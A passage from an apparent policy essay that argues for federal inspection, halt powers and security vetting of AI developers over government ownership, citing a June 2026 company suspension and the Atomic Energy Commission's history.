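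The June 2026 suspension showed that a government can stop a company quickly without owning it. Congress could give a federal agency the power to order an immediate halt, which the company could then challenge in court, as California's experts proposed for their state. The agency could also order several developers to slow down together, which would remove much of the domestic race that a merger is supposed to end.

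The strongest argument for government ownership is security, because inspectors who find that a developer's defenses are weak can't themselves keep out a foreign intelligence service. But the government already protects secrets at private defense contractors by vetting employees and inspecting facilities. It could require the same of AI developers and help them with the hardest parts. The case for taking over the most sensitive work would be much stronger if the companies still couldn't protect their models, or if they repeatedly deceived inspectors.

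Starting with inspection also keeps more options open. If inspection proves inadequate, the government can ask Congress for a veto, board seats or ownership, using the inspection records to justify the request. Giving up control is harder once an agency, its contractors and its supporters in Congress depend on it. Congress took 20 years to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power from its job of regulating it.
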